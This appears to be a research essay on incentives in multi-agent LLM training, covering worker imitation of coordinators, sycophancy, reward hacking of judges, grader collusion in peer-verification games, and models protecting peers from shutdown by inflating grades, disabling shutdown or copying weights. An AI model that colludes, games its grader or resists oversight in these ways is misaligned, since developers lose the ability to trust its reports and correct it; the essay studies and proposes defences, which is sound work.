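With the hint, the two come apart. The best estimate has the form $ax + bh$, with weights chosen so that the remaining error is uncorrelated with both $x$ and $h$. The variances of $x$ and $h$ are 2 and 3, and their covariance is 1. To estimate the truth, the weights must satisfy

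$$2a + b = 1, \qquad a + 3b = 1,$$

and to match the coordinator they must satisfy

$$2a + b = 1, \qquad a + 3b = 2.$$

Only the last number differs. The hint contains the coordinator's noise as well as the true price, so it is more closely related to the coordinator's signal than to the price. The solutions are $0.4x + 0.2h$ for the price and $0.2x + 0.6h$ for the coordinator's signal.

| Worker's report | Average squared distance from coordinator's signal | Average squared error against the truth | Coordinator's remaining variance |
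|---|---|---|---|
| $x/2$, no hint | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| $0.4x + 0.2h$ | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| $0.2x + 0.6h$ | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| $c$, known exactly | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The last column gives the variance in the price that remains after the coordinator combines the report with its own signal, assuming it knows the worker's formula. This variance is 1/2 with the coordinator's signal alone and would fall to 1/3 if the worker reported its actual finding. The report that best matches the coordinator achieves only a seventh of that reduction. If the worker knows the coordinator's signal exactly, it repeats that signal, and the report doesn't reduce the variance at all.

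The same thing happens when the coordinator simply accepts or rejects each report. If it accepts any report within half a unit of its own signal, switching from the honest report to the matching one raises the acceptance rate from 38% to 48% but lowers the share of reports within half a unit of the truth from 57% to 42%.

A coordinator does worse still if it mistakes the worker's echo for an independent signal and combines it with its own. It then calculates a remaining variance of 1/3, but its actual average squared error is 5/9, which is higher than if it had ignored the worker.

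Hints also make research less worthwhile. Without a hint, research reduces the worker's expected squared distance to the coordinator's signal from 2 to 1.5. With a hint, the same research reduces it only from 0.67 to 0.60. If the developers penalize the worker for using time or tokens, it may get a higher reward by skipping the research.

Economists disagree about how much of this loss is unavoidable. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, argue that a well-designed contract can get both full effort and truthful reports. In the example, the coordinator could ask for $x$ and $h$ separately, calculate $0.2x + 0.6h$ itself and grade that number. Because the coordinator does the shading, the worker would gain nothing by misstating either figure, and the coordinator would still learn $x$. But this requires a worker that can report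 its hint separately from its finding, which a language model may not be able to do if it has absorbed its coordinator's preferences through training.

### Where the hints come from

The subtask itself is the most direct source of hints about the coordinator's opinion. If the coordinator writes "confirm that an electric bus costs about €500,000", the worker knows almost exactly what answer is expected before it opens a document. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men*, a blog post on Prendergast's model, argues that a supervisor who wants effort should hide their own opinion for as long as possible. It adds that real supervisors often do the reverse, perhaps because their own superiors judge them by whether their staff agree with them.

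If the coordinator hides information, though, a worker may spend its time finding a tender the coordinator has already read. De Bettignies and Zabojnik analyse this trade-off in a model where the worker earns a reward when the final estimate is close to the truth, rather than to the manager's opinion. Sharing information makes research easier but makes the worker's own contribution matter less, so it increases effort only if research becomes much easier. The more precise the manager's information is, the less often the manager shares it. A coordinator could share documents without its conclusions, although a careful worker might infer them.

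Earlier grades are another source, since a system's memory can pass them on to the next worker even if the instructions are neutral.

Workers that share a base model with the coordinator, as in Agent Swarm and LEAD-RL, may not need an explicit hint to imitate it, because the two probably make some of the same mistakes. If the noise in $x$ and the noise in $c$ have a correlation of 0.5 and the worker gets no hint, the best estimate of the truth is still $x/2$, but the report that best matches the coordinator is $0.75x$, so the worker is now rewarded for overstating the finding. Even if the worker reports honestly, the coordinator's remaining variance is 0.43 instead of 0.33, because models with similar errors are worse at correcting each other.

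Finally, repeated training can teach a worker its coordinator's opinions even if no one states them. If the attempts closest to the coordinator's view get the best grades, GRPO reinforces whatever those attempts have in common. Yue and Vance found that habits of form carried over to new questions much more than particular wrong answers did. A worker is therefore more likely to learn that its coordinator trusts official documents or expects high prices than to learn the coordinator's opinion of a bus neither of them has seen.

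Competition between workers can strengthen the incentive to imitate the coordinator. Nyman and Cummins (2007), in *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, modelled employees competing for promotion and found that they agree too much with their supervisor's preconceptions when the supervisor's initial opinion is strong and little information arrives later. A coordinator that picks one of several workers' drafts runs a similar contest. GRPO resembles a tournament less closely, because it compares attempts by a single policy.

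### Copying style, conclusions and reasoning

Copying a coordinator's style is often harmless or even useful. If all three workers use the coordinator's headings and put figures in tables, the coordinator can merge their drafts more easily without losing information. Copying becomes harmful when the style leaves out information. A coordinator that writes without caveats might give higher grades to drafts without them, and the cost worker would then learn to drop the note that its price is three years old.

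When a worker agrees with its coordinator's conclusion, the reason matters. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of how people take advice from several AI systems, distinguishes informational conformity, in which people follow others because they assume the others are more likely to be right, from normative conformity, in which they go along to gain acceptance or avoid social penalties. In the worked example, an honest worker already gives the hint a weight of 0.2, because the coordinator's opinion is evidence about the price. Raising the weight to 0.6 corresponds to normative conformity, because it improves the worker's grade but makes its estimate worse. The more accurate the coordinator is, the less the honest and imitative reports differ, and copying a coordinator that already has the right answer doesn't make the estimate less accurate.

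This distinction is hard to measure in language models. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) notes that most research uses questions with correct answers, which makes agreement look like an attempt to combine information. It also cites studies showing that people are more likely to go along outwardly, known as public conformity, when they expect to be evaluated. Those studies do not show whether a grade has the same effect on a language model.

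A worker can also copy the coordinator's reasoning while reaching its own conclusion. Suppose the coordinator compares buses by purchase price and ignores the cost of chargers. A worker that adopts this method can search honestly, cite real documents and return a figure the coordinator has never seen, yet make the same mistake. The shared mistake is harder to notice than a repeated figure. But workers sometimes have to share a method, because the coordinator can't compare diesel and electric buses if each worker defines cost differently.

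Changing the worker's evidence while holding the coordinator's opinion fixed can reveal harmful imitation. If a tender document now gives a much higher price but the worker's report hardly changes, the report adds little to what the coordinator already believed.

Some tricks can raise a worker's grade without imitating the judge. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes one of them, self-praise, and bases part of the reward on fixed rules that praise could not influence. Self-praise could work on many coordinators, whatever their opinions or writing styles, so a rising grade alone isn't evidence of imitation.

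### When the judge and the policy are the same model

In self-rewarding training, the extreme case of shared ancestry, one model writes answers and judges them, and its verdicts become the reward. Zhou's mathematics experiment used this method, and acceptance rose without any gain in accuracy.

Zhou had four other models judge the same answers. If the policy had learned only its own judge's peculiarities, its wrong answers should have convinced that judge and few others. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted before and after training in one run. The last column gives the fooled fraction defined earlier, which adjusts for how lenient each judge already was.

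| Judge | Before | After | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 65.1% | 90.6% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 0.46 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 0.17 |

The new answers fooled Gemma, which comes from a different company, nearly as much as they fooled the policy's own judge. The policy had therefore learned something about making answers look correct in general. Llama was much harder to fool, so part of the effect may still be specific to certain judges, but imitation of one judge can't explain most of it.

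The outcome also varied between runs. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma as both policy and judge, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 percentage points in three of five runs, with no significant change in accuracy. The other two runs showed no rise.

Longer training can reveal problems that short runs miss. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on its own answers to questions about its work, such as whether a solution was correct. Accuracy improved strongly at first but much later fell sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that its evaluator approved. Giving the evaluator known answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. This fits the yes-men model, which assumes that the truth is never revealed, though the experiment doesn't show whether the wrong solutions resembled the evaluator's own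 opinions.

Rewarding agreement can also eliminate a model's less common answers, including correct ones. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that if a model answers a question several times and is rewarded for each answer that matches the most common one, idealised training drives it towards always giving the answer it initially found most probable, right or wrong. A worker that starts out answering €500,000 in 50% of its attempts and the correct €560,000 in 40% would eventually stop giving the correct answer. The proof concerns a model's agreement with itself, but a coordinator built on the same model would often favour the same answer.

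Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, observed a loss of variety in practice. They trained models for counselling and creative writing on scores from a preference model, which predicts which answer people would like better. Patterns that the preference model favoured spread to most of the responses and even appeared in the trained models' reasoning, which it didn't score. Training on what a grader likes can therefore also change behaviour that the grader doesn't see. But a preference model isn't a coordinator with a view of the task, so this shows convergence on a grader's tastes, not on its beliefs.

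### Pleasing a judge without training

A worker can adapt to a judge without any change to its parameters by revising its draft after each round of comments. Pan, He and colleagues studied this with essays in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024). One copy of GPT-3.5 wrote an essay, another scored it and gave written feedback, and the first revised it. Human experts and a model judge outside the loop also scored the essays.

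Pan and colleagues use the term in-context reward hacking for cases where the judge's scores keep rising while the quality that people perceive stays level or falls. The problem was less severe with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5. With GPT-3.5, it was worse when the author and the judge saw the same conversation context than when they saw different contexts.

This setup is closer to a working team than the self-training experiments are, because a coordinator that sends drafts back with comments creates the same kind of loop. One possible explanation is that the author learns from the shared history what the judge will look for, and the judge learns what improvements to expect. A coordinator could grade the revised draft without rereading its earlier comments, but it might then miss that the worker had ignored one. Since one model played both parts, the study doesn't show how quickly a worker would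 adapt to an unrelated coordinator.

### Agreeing with a stated view

Researchers have studied deference most closely in models that talk to people, where it is called sycophancy. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises a finding by Sharma and colleagues that human raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training models to score well on models of those preferences sometimes made their answers more agreeable and less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering to be reliable. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, calls reinforcement learning a primary cause of sycophancy and warns that sycophancy affects how agents plan and make decisions.

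*Epistemic Traps* (2026) models an agent that can either agree with a user's mistaken belief or correct it, where agreeing is more likely to win approval. An agent that learns from this feedback with a simplified model of people's preferences settles on agreeing. In Prendergast's model, by contrast, the supervisor has no preference for agreement and uses their own estimate to judge the worker only because they have nothing better. Training a coordinator to welcome disagreement could therefore reduce sycophancy without removing the incentive in Prendergast's model.

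Telling agents who is in charge may have little effect. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) describes experiments by Anthropic in which groups of agents failed to combine evidence that each held privately. In separate experiments, a prompt that set up a hierarchy changed little. This is some reason to doubt that workers defer to a coordinator merely because of its position, but it doesn't show what they would learn if deference earned better grades.

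### How to measure imitation directly

No published experiment appears to have trained workers on grades from the coordinator that uses their work and then measured whether they imitate that coordinator. The worked example suggests a way to run such an experiment.

Researchers could invent several hundred products and draw their true prices at random. The worker and the coordinator would each get documents containing a different noisy estimate of each product's price, and in some tasks the instructions would reveal the coordinator's approximate initial estimate. The coordinator would grade the worker's report without seeing the true price, then use the report to write a final estimate.

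Before any training, the researchers should change the coordinator's documents and have it grade the same reports again. If its grades don't depend on how far a report is from its own estimate, the yes-men model doesn't apply to that coordinator. If the grades do depend on that distance, the researchers could train one group of workers on the coordinator's grades with hints, a second on its grades without hints, and a third with hints but graded against the known prices.

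For each group with hints, they would fit the reports to

$$r = ax + bh.$$

With the noise levels in the example, a worker that aims at the truth should approach $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.2$, while one that matches the coordinator should approach $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.6$. If other variation in the reports has a standard deviation of about 1, a hundred reports would estimate $b$ to within about 0.13, which is enough to tell the two apart. Training would take the most compute. Zhou's five Gemma runs split three to two, so each group would need at least five runs.

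Further tests on the same workers could show what kind of imitation they had learned. Another model could rewrite their reports in neutral prose, and if the improvement in grades disappeared, style was responsible. Giving the coordinator a faulty method, such as one that leaves out the cost of chargers, would show whether workers adopt its reasoning. A second coordinator with different opinions could also grade all the reports. If the trained workers' grades improved as much under it as under their own coordinator, they had probably learned to be persuasive in general. If $b$ rose no further under the coordinator's grades than under the known prices, that would count against the yes-men account.

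## When does a grader collude with the agents it grades?

A grader is likely to collude when it gets more reward by approving work than by checking it and nobody else finds out whether the work was right. Whether a coordinator is in that position depends on what its developers reward it for. The best evidence comes from pairs of equal agents that check each other's work, not from a coordinator and workers that train together on the coordinator's grades.

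### Does using the work keep the coordinator honest?

A coordinator has an incentive to grade honestly that an ordinary judge lacks, because a bad draft can spoil the result the coordinator has to deliver. How strong this incentive is depends on how the developers reward the result.

Suppose the cost worker's draft is right with probability $p$. The coordinator can approve it unread, or it can open the tender document at a cost $c$ and send a wrong draft back for correction at a further cost $k$. Assume that the check catches every error, the correction always works, and a right report always earns a reward of 1. Let $f$ be the chance that a report with a wrong price earns the full reward anyway. Approving unread then earns $p + (1-p)f$ on average, and checking earns $1 - c - (1-p)k$, so checking pays when

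$$(1-p)(1-f-k) > c.$$

The developers' choice of reward determines $f$. If they check the finished report against real prices, $f$ is 0. If another judge scores the merged report, $f$ is that judge's false-positive rate. If they reward the coordinator for each subtask it approves, $f$ is 1.

In the table, $p$ is 0.87, how often agents were right in an experiment described below. The costs, $c = 0.05$ and $k = 0.2$, are made up. The judge's false-positive rates are the 16% and 47% that Haosen Wang measured for the most accurate judge in that study, before and after a small policy trained against it.

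| What earns the coordinator its reward | $f$ | Approve unread | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final result, verified against real prices | 0 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Judge's score of the merged report, before training | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Judge's score of the merged report, after training | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Number of approved subtasks | 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

If a coordinator is rewarded for approving subtasks, checking the drafts lowers its reward, however bad they are. The coordinator and its workers both gain from unjustified approvals, so granting them is collusion. Moonshot's temporary bonus for completed subtasks could be such a reward.

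When another judge scores the merged report, the coordinator has an incentive to check the agents' work only while that judge is hard to fool. As training exploits the judge's weaknesses, $f$ rises and the incentive disappears. The coordinator may even score higher by keeping the invented price, if the judge gives a lower score to a report that says no price was found.

Verifying the final result works best, but it has limits. In this example, checking stops being worthwhile for the coordinator once workers are right about 94% of the time. Replacing workers that are right 87% of the time with workers that are right 95% of the time would lower the share of correct prices from 100% to 95%, because the coordinator would stop checking. Checking also stops being worthwhile if the rest of the report is wrong half the time, since fixing the price then makes the report correct only half as often.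 Skipping the check is neglect rather than collusion, because the coordinator still loses reward whenever a wrong price spoils a report. Developers can also verify results only for questions whose answers they already know, which excludes the council's question.

### Tirole's condition for preventing side deals

Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) models what happens when a supervisor and a worker can make a deal. A principal, such as the owner of a firm, relies on the supervisor for information about the worker, or agent. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence that the agent wants to keep from the principal, such as proof that a job was easy. The supervisor can hide this evidence but can't forge any, so the agent may pay the supervisor to report having found nothing.

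Let $s_R$ and $a_R$ be what the supervisor and the agent receive when the supervisor reports the evidence, and $s_H$ and $a_H$ what they receive when the supervisor hides it. They have nothing to gain from a deal if

$$s_R + a_R \ge s_H + a_H, \qquad\text{or}\qquad s_R - s_H \ge a_H - a_R.$$

To prevent collusion, the coordinator's bonus for reporting a worker must be at least as large as the worker's loss from the report. If a worker's reward is 1 when an invented price is accepted and 0 when it is rejected, the coordinator must get at least 1 more for exposing the price than for accepting it. A smaller bonus may be enough if the worker has no good way to reward the coordinator for staying silent.

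A worker can't transfer its reward to the coordinator, but it can submit drafts that are quick to approve. Agents that grade each other have more to offer, because each can approve the other's work in return. If one model is both coordinator and worker, as in LEAD-RL, no exchange is needed, because rewards for either role change the same parameters. LEAD-RL avoids the problem by taking its reward from a judge that has the reference answer, so approval alone earns no reward.

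Tirole's assumption about forgery fits language models poorly. A coordinator can write a convincing account of an error that doesn't exist, so a bonus for exposing errors would also reward false accusations unless someone verified them.

### How two agents learn to approve unseen work

Tirole's supervisor and agent know they are making a deal. In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026), Shi, Zhang and Yang built a game in which two agents can come to collude without making a deal. The agents are peers, so neither assigns work to the other or uses the other's results. The experiment doesn't train them, and they change their behaviour only through what they remember of earlier episodes.

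The game in *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) has ten episodes. In each episode, every agent uses tools to solve its own task, such as deciding whether a piece of code has a bug, and the software logs every tool call. The agents then exchange five rounds of messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. Under the rules, an agent may accept only on the basis of its peer's log, with nothing left out, changed or summarised.

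The log never arrives. It is usually 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, and five messages of at most 200 characters each can carry only 1,000. The rule therefore allows only a rejection.

The reward does not depend on whether an agent follows the rule. Each agent receives 10 points if it rightly judges whether its peer's work was correct, and another 10 if the peer rightly judges the agent's work. An agent that rejects correct work because the log is missing therefore reads that it "reached the wrong verdict". It then writes a private note on what it has learned and keeps the note for later episodes.

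In one run that Luo and colleagues reproduce, an agent followed the rule to reject work without the raw log and repeatedly received feedback that its verdict was wrong. By the fourth episode it had written, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and it accepted the work. This time it received feedback that its verdict was right. Its peer had drawn the same lesson, and from then on the two agents accepted each other's work without the log.

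An episode counts as collusive if both agents accept without the log. The table below shows how many of ten runs with an untrained 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model were collusive at each episode.

| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collusive runs out of ten | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Both agents followed the rule at the start, so they evidently understood it. On average, they gave in after having two rejections contradicted. Once an agent had accepted without the log and received the reward, it accepted again in the next episode 98% of the time.

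The private notes appear to be an important step. In the runs that Shi, Zhang and Yang released, 98 of 100 agents using this Qwen model wrote a note that loosened the rule before they first accepted without the log. Among agents that were still rejecting, 63.8% accepted in the next episode after such a note, compared with 11.4% after other notes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2% and 0%. The notes might only record a change already under way, but either way a developer can use them to spot the change before the agent accepts without the log.

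The behaviour is common. Across ten models, Shi, Zhang and Yang found it in 93.6% of runs.

### Why a penalty for harm has to be so large

The drift follows from the arithmetic of the reward. Suppose an agent has no log and its peer's work is correct with probability $p$. Accepting earns 10 points whenever the peer is right, and rejecting earns 10 whenever the peer is wrong. The expected rewards are

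$$\text{accept: } 10p, \qquad \text{reject: } 10(1-p),$$

so blind approval pays more whenever $p$ is above one half. The peers in this game are right 87% of the time, so accepting earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting earns 1.3.

Developers might try to fix this with an extra penalty for accepting faulty work. Luo and colleagues analyse a reward of +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one, with an additional penalty $\lambda$ for accepting work that turns out to be wrong. Without the log, the expected rewards are

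$$\text{accept: } p - (1-p)(1+\lambda), \qquad \text{reject: } (1-p) - p.$$

Accepting is better when $2p > (1-p)(2+\lambda)$, which rearranges to

$$\lambda < \frac{4p-2}{1-p}.$$

At $p = 0.87$ the right-hand side is 1.48 divided by 0.13, or about 11.4, so the penalty must exceed about 11 times the reward for a right verdict before rejecting becomes the better choice. At 95% accuracy it must exceed 36 times the reward, and at 99% it must exceed 196 times. As peers become more reliable, the penalty applies less often and has to grow to make up for it. Such a large penalty makes training unstable, because rare mistakes dominate the reward.

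The impossible rule can't be the whole reason these agents accept work without the complete log. One could defend doing so when the rule can't be satisfied, since the peer is usually right and a reviewer that rejects everything is useless. But the same model also played a version of the game in which the agents could send the whole log, and 47.5% of its verdicts still accepted the peer's work without it. Only 40.5% accepted correct work with the log. The habit also lets faulty work through. Across both versions, the model rejected just 25% of the defective work it reviewed.

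### Does the habit outlast the reward?

If the reward alone kept the agents colluding, removing it should stop them. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested this with a shorter version of the game, with only code tasks and two rounds of messages. Cahyono saved the memories of 45 pairs, 15 for each of three models, once both agents in a pair had accepted without the log in two episodes. Each pair then resumed from that point several times, with a different change each time. The table gives the share of the next three to five episodes in which both agents accepted.

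| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty, with audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The penalty applied to every acceptance without the log, whether or not the work was correct. Such an acceptance now earned $10p - 10$ points on average, which is at most zero, while a rejection earned $10(1-p)$, which is at least zero. Rejecting was therefore the better choice, but the agents mostly kept accepting. At first they saw only a lower total, so they may not have worked out why they were losing points. An audit message that named the violation helped GPT-6-Luna a great deal and the other two only a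 little.

Memory mattered more than the current incentive. After the reward stopped, a fresh agent that replaced one member of a pair never accepted without the log, but its experienced partner still did so in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. Deleting only part of the memory usually didn't end the collusion.

Letting the agents send complete logs was the most reliable remedy. When Cahyono made one agent's work faulty in these episodes, the other accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases. The agents could therefore still check work, and did so when they had the logs.

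Cahyono chose only pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes, so the rates may overstate how persistent the habit is in general. The agents also kept a full transcript of the game. A coordinator that keeps only short summaries might lose the habit sooner, or the summaries might preserve only the loosened rule.

### Training agents to insist on the evidence

PROVE, the method Luo and colleagues propose, changes the agents without changing the game. The agents still see the original points and feedback, but their training uses a different reward, which depends on whether the evidence arrived.

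| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, verdict right | +1 | +1 |
| Complete log received, verdict wrong | −1 | −1 |
| Complete log not received | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting earns more than accepting for every value of $p$, so the developers don't need to tune a penalty. With the log, a correct verdict earns more than refusing to judge, so an agent can't do best by rejecting everything. A program decides whether the log arrived by cutting it into 50-character pieces and checking that at least 99% of them appear in the peer's messages. This check uses no language model that the agents could persuade.

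PROVE uses GRPO but doesn't give every part of a run the same advantage. Under standard GRPO, a run with one unsupported acceptance would get a positive advantage when compared with a run with two, and training would reinforce the acceptance along with everything else in the run. PROVE instead compares each verdict with the verdicts at the same point in other runs of the same tasks. It rewards a private note according to the verdict that follows it, and an agent's work on its own task according to whether the answer is correct. After four rounds of training, agents solved 86.7% of their tasks with the reward for correct answers and 80.8% without it. Training a model to review can therefore make it worse at solving tasks when the same parameters are used for both, as they are in several coordinator systems.

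Luo and colleagues trained the Qwen model on 192 runs of six episodes, then tested it on ten new task sequences of ten episodes each.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which both agents accept without the log | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Individual verdicts that accept without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Agents' own tasks solved | 87.0% | 86.5% |

The first two rows come from the version with short messages. The 1.0% is one episode out of 100. The ten untrained models in the original study colluded in 14% to 85% of episodes on the same sequences, and Claude Opus 4.6, which solved the most tasks, colluded in 82%.

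The trained agents kept rejecting, so they read 164 messages calling a rejection wrong, compared with 50 for the untrained agents. They still loosened the rule in their notes after 32% of these messages, compared with 78% for the untrained agents. But they then accepted without the log only 9% of the time, compared with 72%.

The result occurs even when only one of the agents has been trained. When paired with an untrained agent, a trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, while the untrained agent behaved as before. The result also held when Luo and colleagues reworded the rule or changed the length of the messages.

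PROVE mainly teaches agents to follow the rule and does much less to improve their ability to find faults. When the log couldn't arrive, the share of verdicts that accepted defective work fell from 10.5% to 0.5%, as one would expect from agents that reject nearly everything. When the log could arrive, the share fell only from 9.0% to 7.5%, as implied by the totals for both versions of the game. In that version, the trained agents still accepted work without a complete log in 33% of verdicts. The 33% is partly due to the program missing logs in a slightly different format, and a looser test lowers it to 21%.

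Luo and colleagues tested all of this in one game with pairs of agents, and nobody has yet tried the method on a coordinator. The method also needs a rule that a program can check using evidence the agents can't alter. A rule that the coordinator must open the cited tender document before accepting a price would qualify, since the system can record which files it opened. Deciding whether the document supports the price takes judgement, which PROVE's training signal can't supply without a known answer.

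### Graders that protect the agents they grade

A grader may also be lenient because of what a low grade would do to the agent. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) examines this in a setting where a low grade leads to another model's shutdown.

The supplement to the follow-up paper, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes the grading scenarios. In one, a model at a fictional company writes a financial report on a product that is another AI agent. Company policy calls for a grade of A, B or C, and a C means shutdown. The accounts show losses, so an honest report gives a C. In another scenario, the model marks 20 of the other agent's answers, which deserve to fail. The agent will be shut down if its average falls below a threshold such as 80%.

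The model also has a memory file that describes 47 rounds of games with the other agent and gives a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. The model receives no instruction to protect the agent. Potter and colleagues measured how often the model raised the grade above the threshold, then subtracted how often it did so when the policy didn't mention shutdown. The subtraction matters because model judges often accept wrong answers for other reasons.

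All eight models showed some form of protective behaviour, more strongly towards agents with a good history. The highest published rates are for actions other than grading. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's parameters to another server in up to 97%. Kahn also reports that, when grading, Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons to mark wrong answers as right. Some models graded accurately when they believed people were watching and otherwise inflated the scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often refused the task openly.

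One objection is that the instructions may have encouraged the behaviour. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that models almost stopped scheming to preserve themselves once prompts no longer stressed the importance of reaching a goal. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation work, told Kahn that its prompts contained no such language. But the standard instructions did tell models that they needed no permission and should keep working until the task was complete, which is milder but not neutral. The follow-up paper therefore includes a version without those lines. It also varies the fictional company, the games and the peer's model family, since each could have encouraged the behaviour.

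*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, mostly confirmed that models protect peers more when relations between them are better, but it did not confirm the size of the effect. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues told the replicators that they also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash, so Google may have changed the model.

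The replication also replaced the threatened agent with a human employee who would lose their job. Four models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI, so loyalty among machines is a poor explanation. The models may be reluctant to cause what they take to be serious harm, or they may be acting out a familiar story about unfair dismissal, but neither study establishes which.

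These graders gain no reward from inflating a score, so their leniency isn't collusion in the sense used here, but it would still distort a coordinator's grades. If the council's coordinator had information that the developers would retire any worker with a poor record, it might approve the invented price to prevent that, even if doing so didn't increase its own reward. However, the scenarios make the consequences unusually explicit, and the graders don't use the work afterwards.

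### Talking about collusion and carrying it out

Developers who suspect collusion might start by reading the agents' messages, but messages can mislead in both directions. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, compare what agents write to each other with what they go on to do. Their agents share out work such as software tickets or hospital transfers, and should maximise a common score $F$. If some of them form a group, the researchers measure the damage as

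$$F(x^*) - F(\tilde x),$$

where $x^*$ is the team's normal allocation of the work and $\tilde x$ is the allocation that results from the group's choices. The group is collusive if this difference exceeds a chosen threshold. Separately, a model judge reads the conversation for signs of collusion.

| | Choices harm the common score | Choices do no clear harm |
|---|---|---|
| Messages plan collusion | Direct collusion | Attempted collusion |
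| Messages look innocent | Hidden collusion | No sign of collusion |

Nakamura and colleagues found many cases of attempted collusion, which they call "collusion on paper". The agents agreed on a plan that would hurt the team, but the actions they then chose often did no harm. They may have coordinated badly, or the plan may have been impossible to carry out. In such a case, a monitor that reads only messages would raise a false alarm about the result.

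The researchers also gave two agents a secret channel without suggesting that they misuse it. Most of the nineteen models showed some tendency to collude. But in one message the paper gives as an example, an agent claims a task that suits its skills and suggests avoiding duplicated work, which looks like ordinary teamwork. Measuring the harm to the common score helps to distinguish collusion from teamwork, provided the comparison allows for honest mistakes, which also lower the score.

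In the peer-verification game, the agents' messages would have been a poor guide to whether they were colluding. Of the 45 pairs whose memories Cahyono saved, only 9 began colluding with an explicit agreement in their messages. In the other 36, an agent loosened the rule on its own. COLOSSEUM's agents don't grade one another, so its rates are weak evidence of how often a coordinator would collude, but the same gap between words and actions could hide a coordinator's neglect. A coordinator can easily write "Checked against the tender document", and only a record of opened files shows whether that is true.

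Larger groups of agents may behave in ways that none of these pairs do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated a break-in at Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, found that the agents were trying to get an evaluation's scorer to pass tasks they couldn't solve. Some agents also helped others when they had nothing to gain themselves. The blog post *Reward sacrifice generalizes* conjectures that training agents to cooperate can teach them to give up their own reward for the group's. If that is right, a coordinator might approve a worker's false report even when doing so lowered its own score, and Tirole's condition would no longer be enough.

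Giving workers the power to report or penalise one another might make collusion riskier, but they could also abuse it. A worker that competes for tasks could accuse an honest rival of inventing prices, or threaten to do so unless the rival approved its drafts. This kind of social sanction gaming is only a conjecture about graded teams.

### A weak grader that has nothing to gain

Grades can become less accurate even if the grader has no incentive to inflate them. The Stanford student project that Park describes in *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored "Private" Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor* comes closer than the other experiments here to training workers on a coordinator's grade. Three 8-billion-parameter Llama agents discussed programming problems in a chat that their instructions called private, then submitted code. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model read the chat and the code and gave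 a score from 0 to 1 as the reward. It couldn't see the tests that measured whether the code worked.

This grader doesn't assign tasks or use the code, and its parameters stay fixed. It gains nothing from approving bad work, so if the agents fool it, they are reward hacking rather than colluding with it.

Park compared three ways to divide the reward. Every agent could receive the full team score, or the grader could score each agent separately. Under the third method, called counterfactual credit, an agent $i$ receives

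$$r_i = r - r_{-i},$$

where $r$ is the grader's score for the team and $r_{-i}$ is its score after a fresh sample replaces that agent's contribution. The table shows the results on 50 new problems, averaged over five training runs.

| Reward | Grader's score | Code that passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Shared team score | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
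| Separate score for each agent | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Counterfactual credit | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

The grader gave failing code an average score of 0.61, not far below the 0.73 it gave to working code. It often praised the team's discussion instead of finding the fault.

Separate scores did no better than a shared one, so grading each worker individually may not stop them from coasting. Counterfactual credit did much better, with a difference of 0.03 compared with 0.25. Its improvement over the shared score is about 2.6 standard errors. The evidence that it also produced more working code is weaker, at about 1.5 standard errors.

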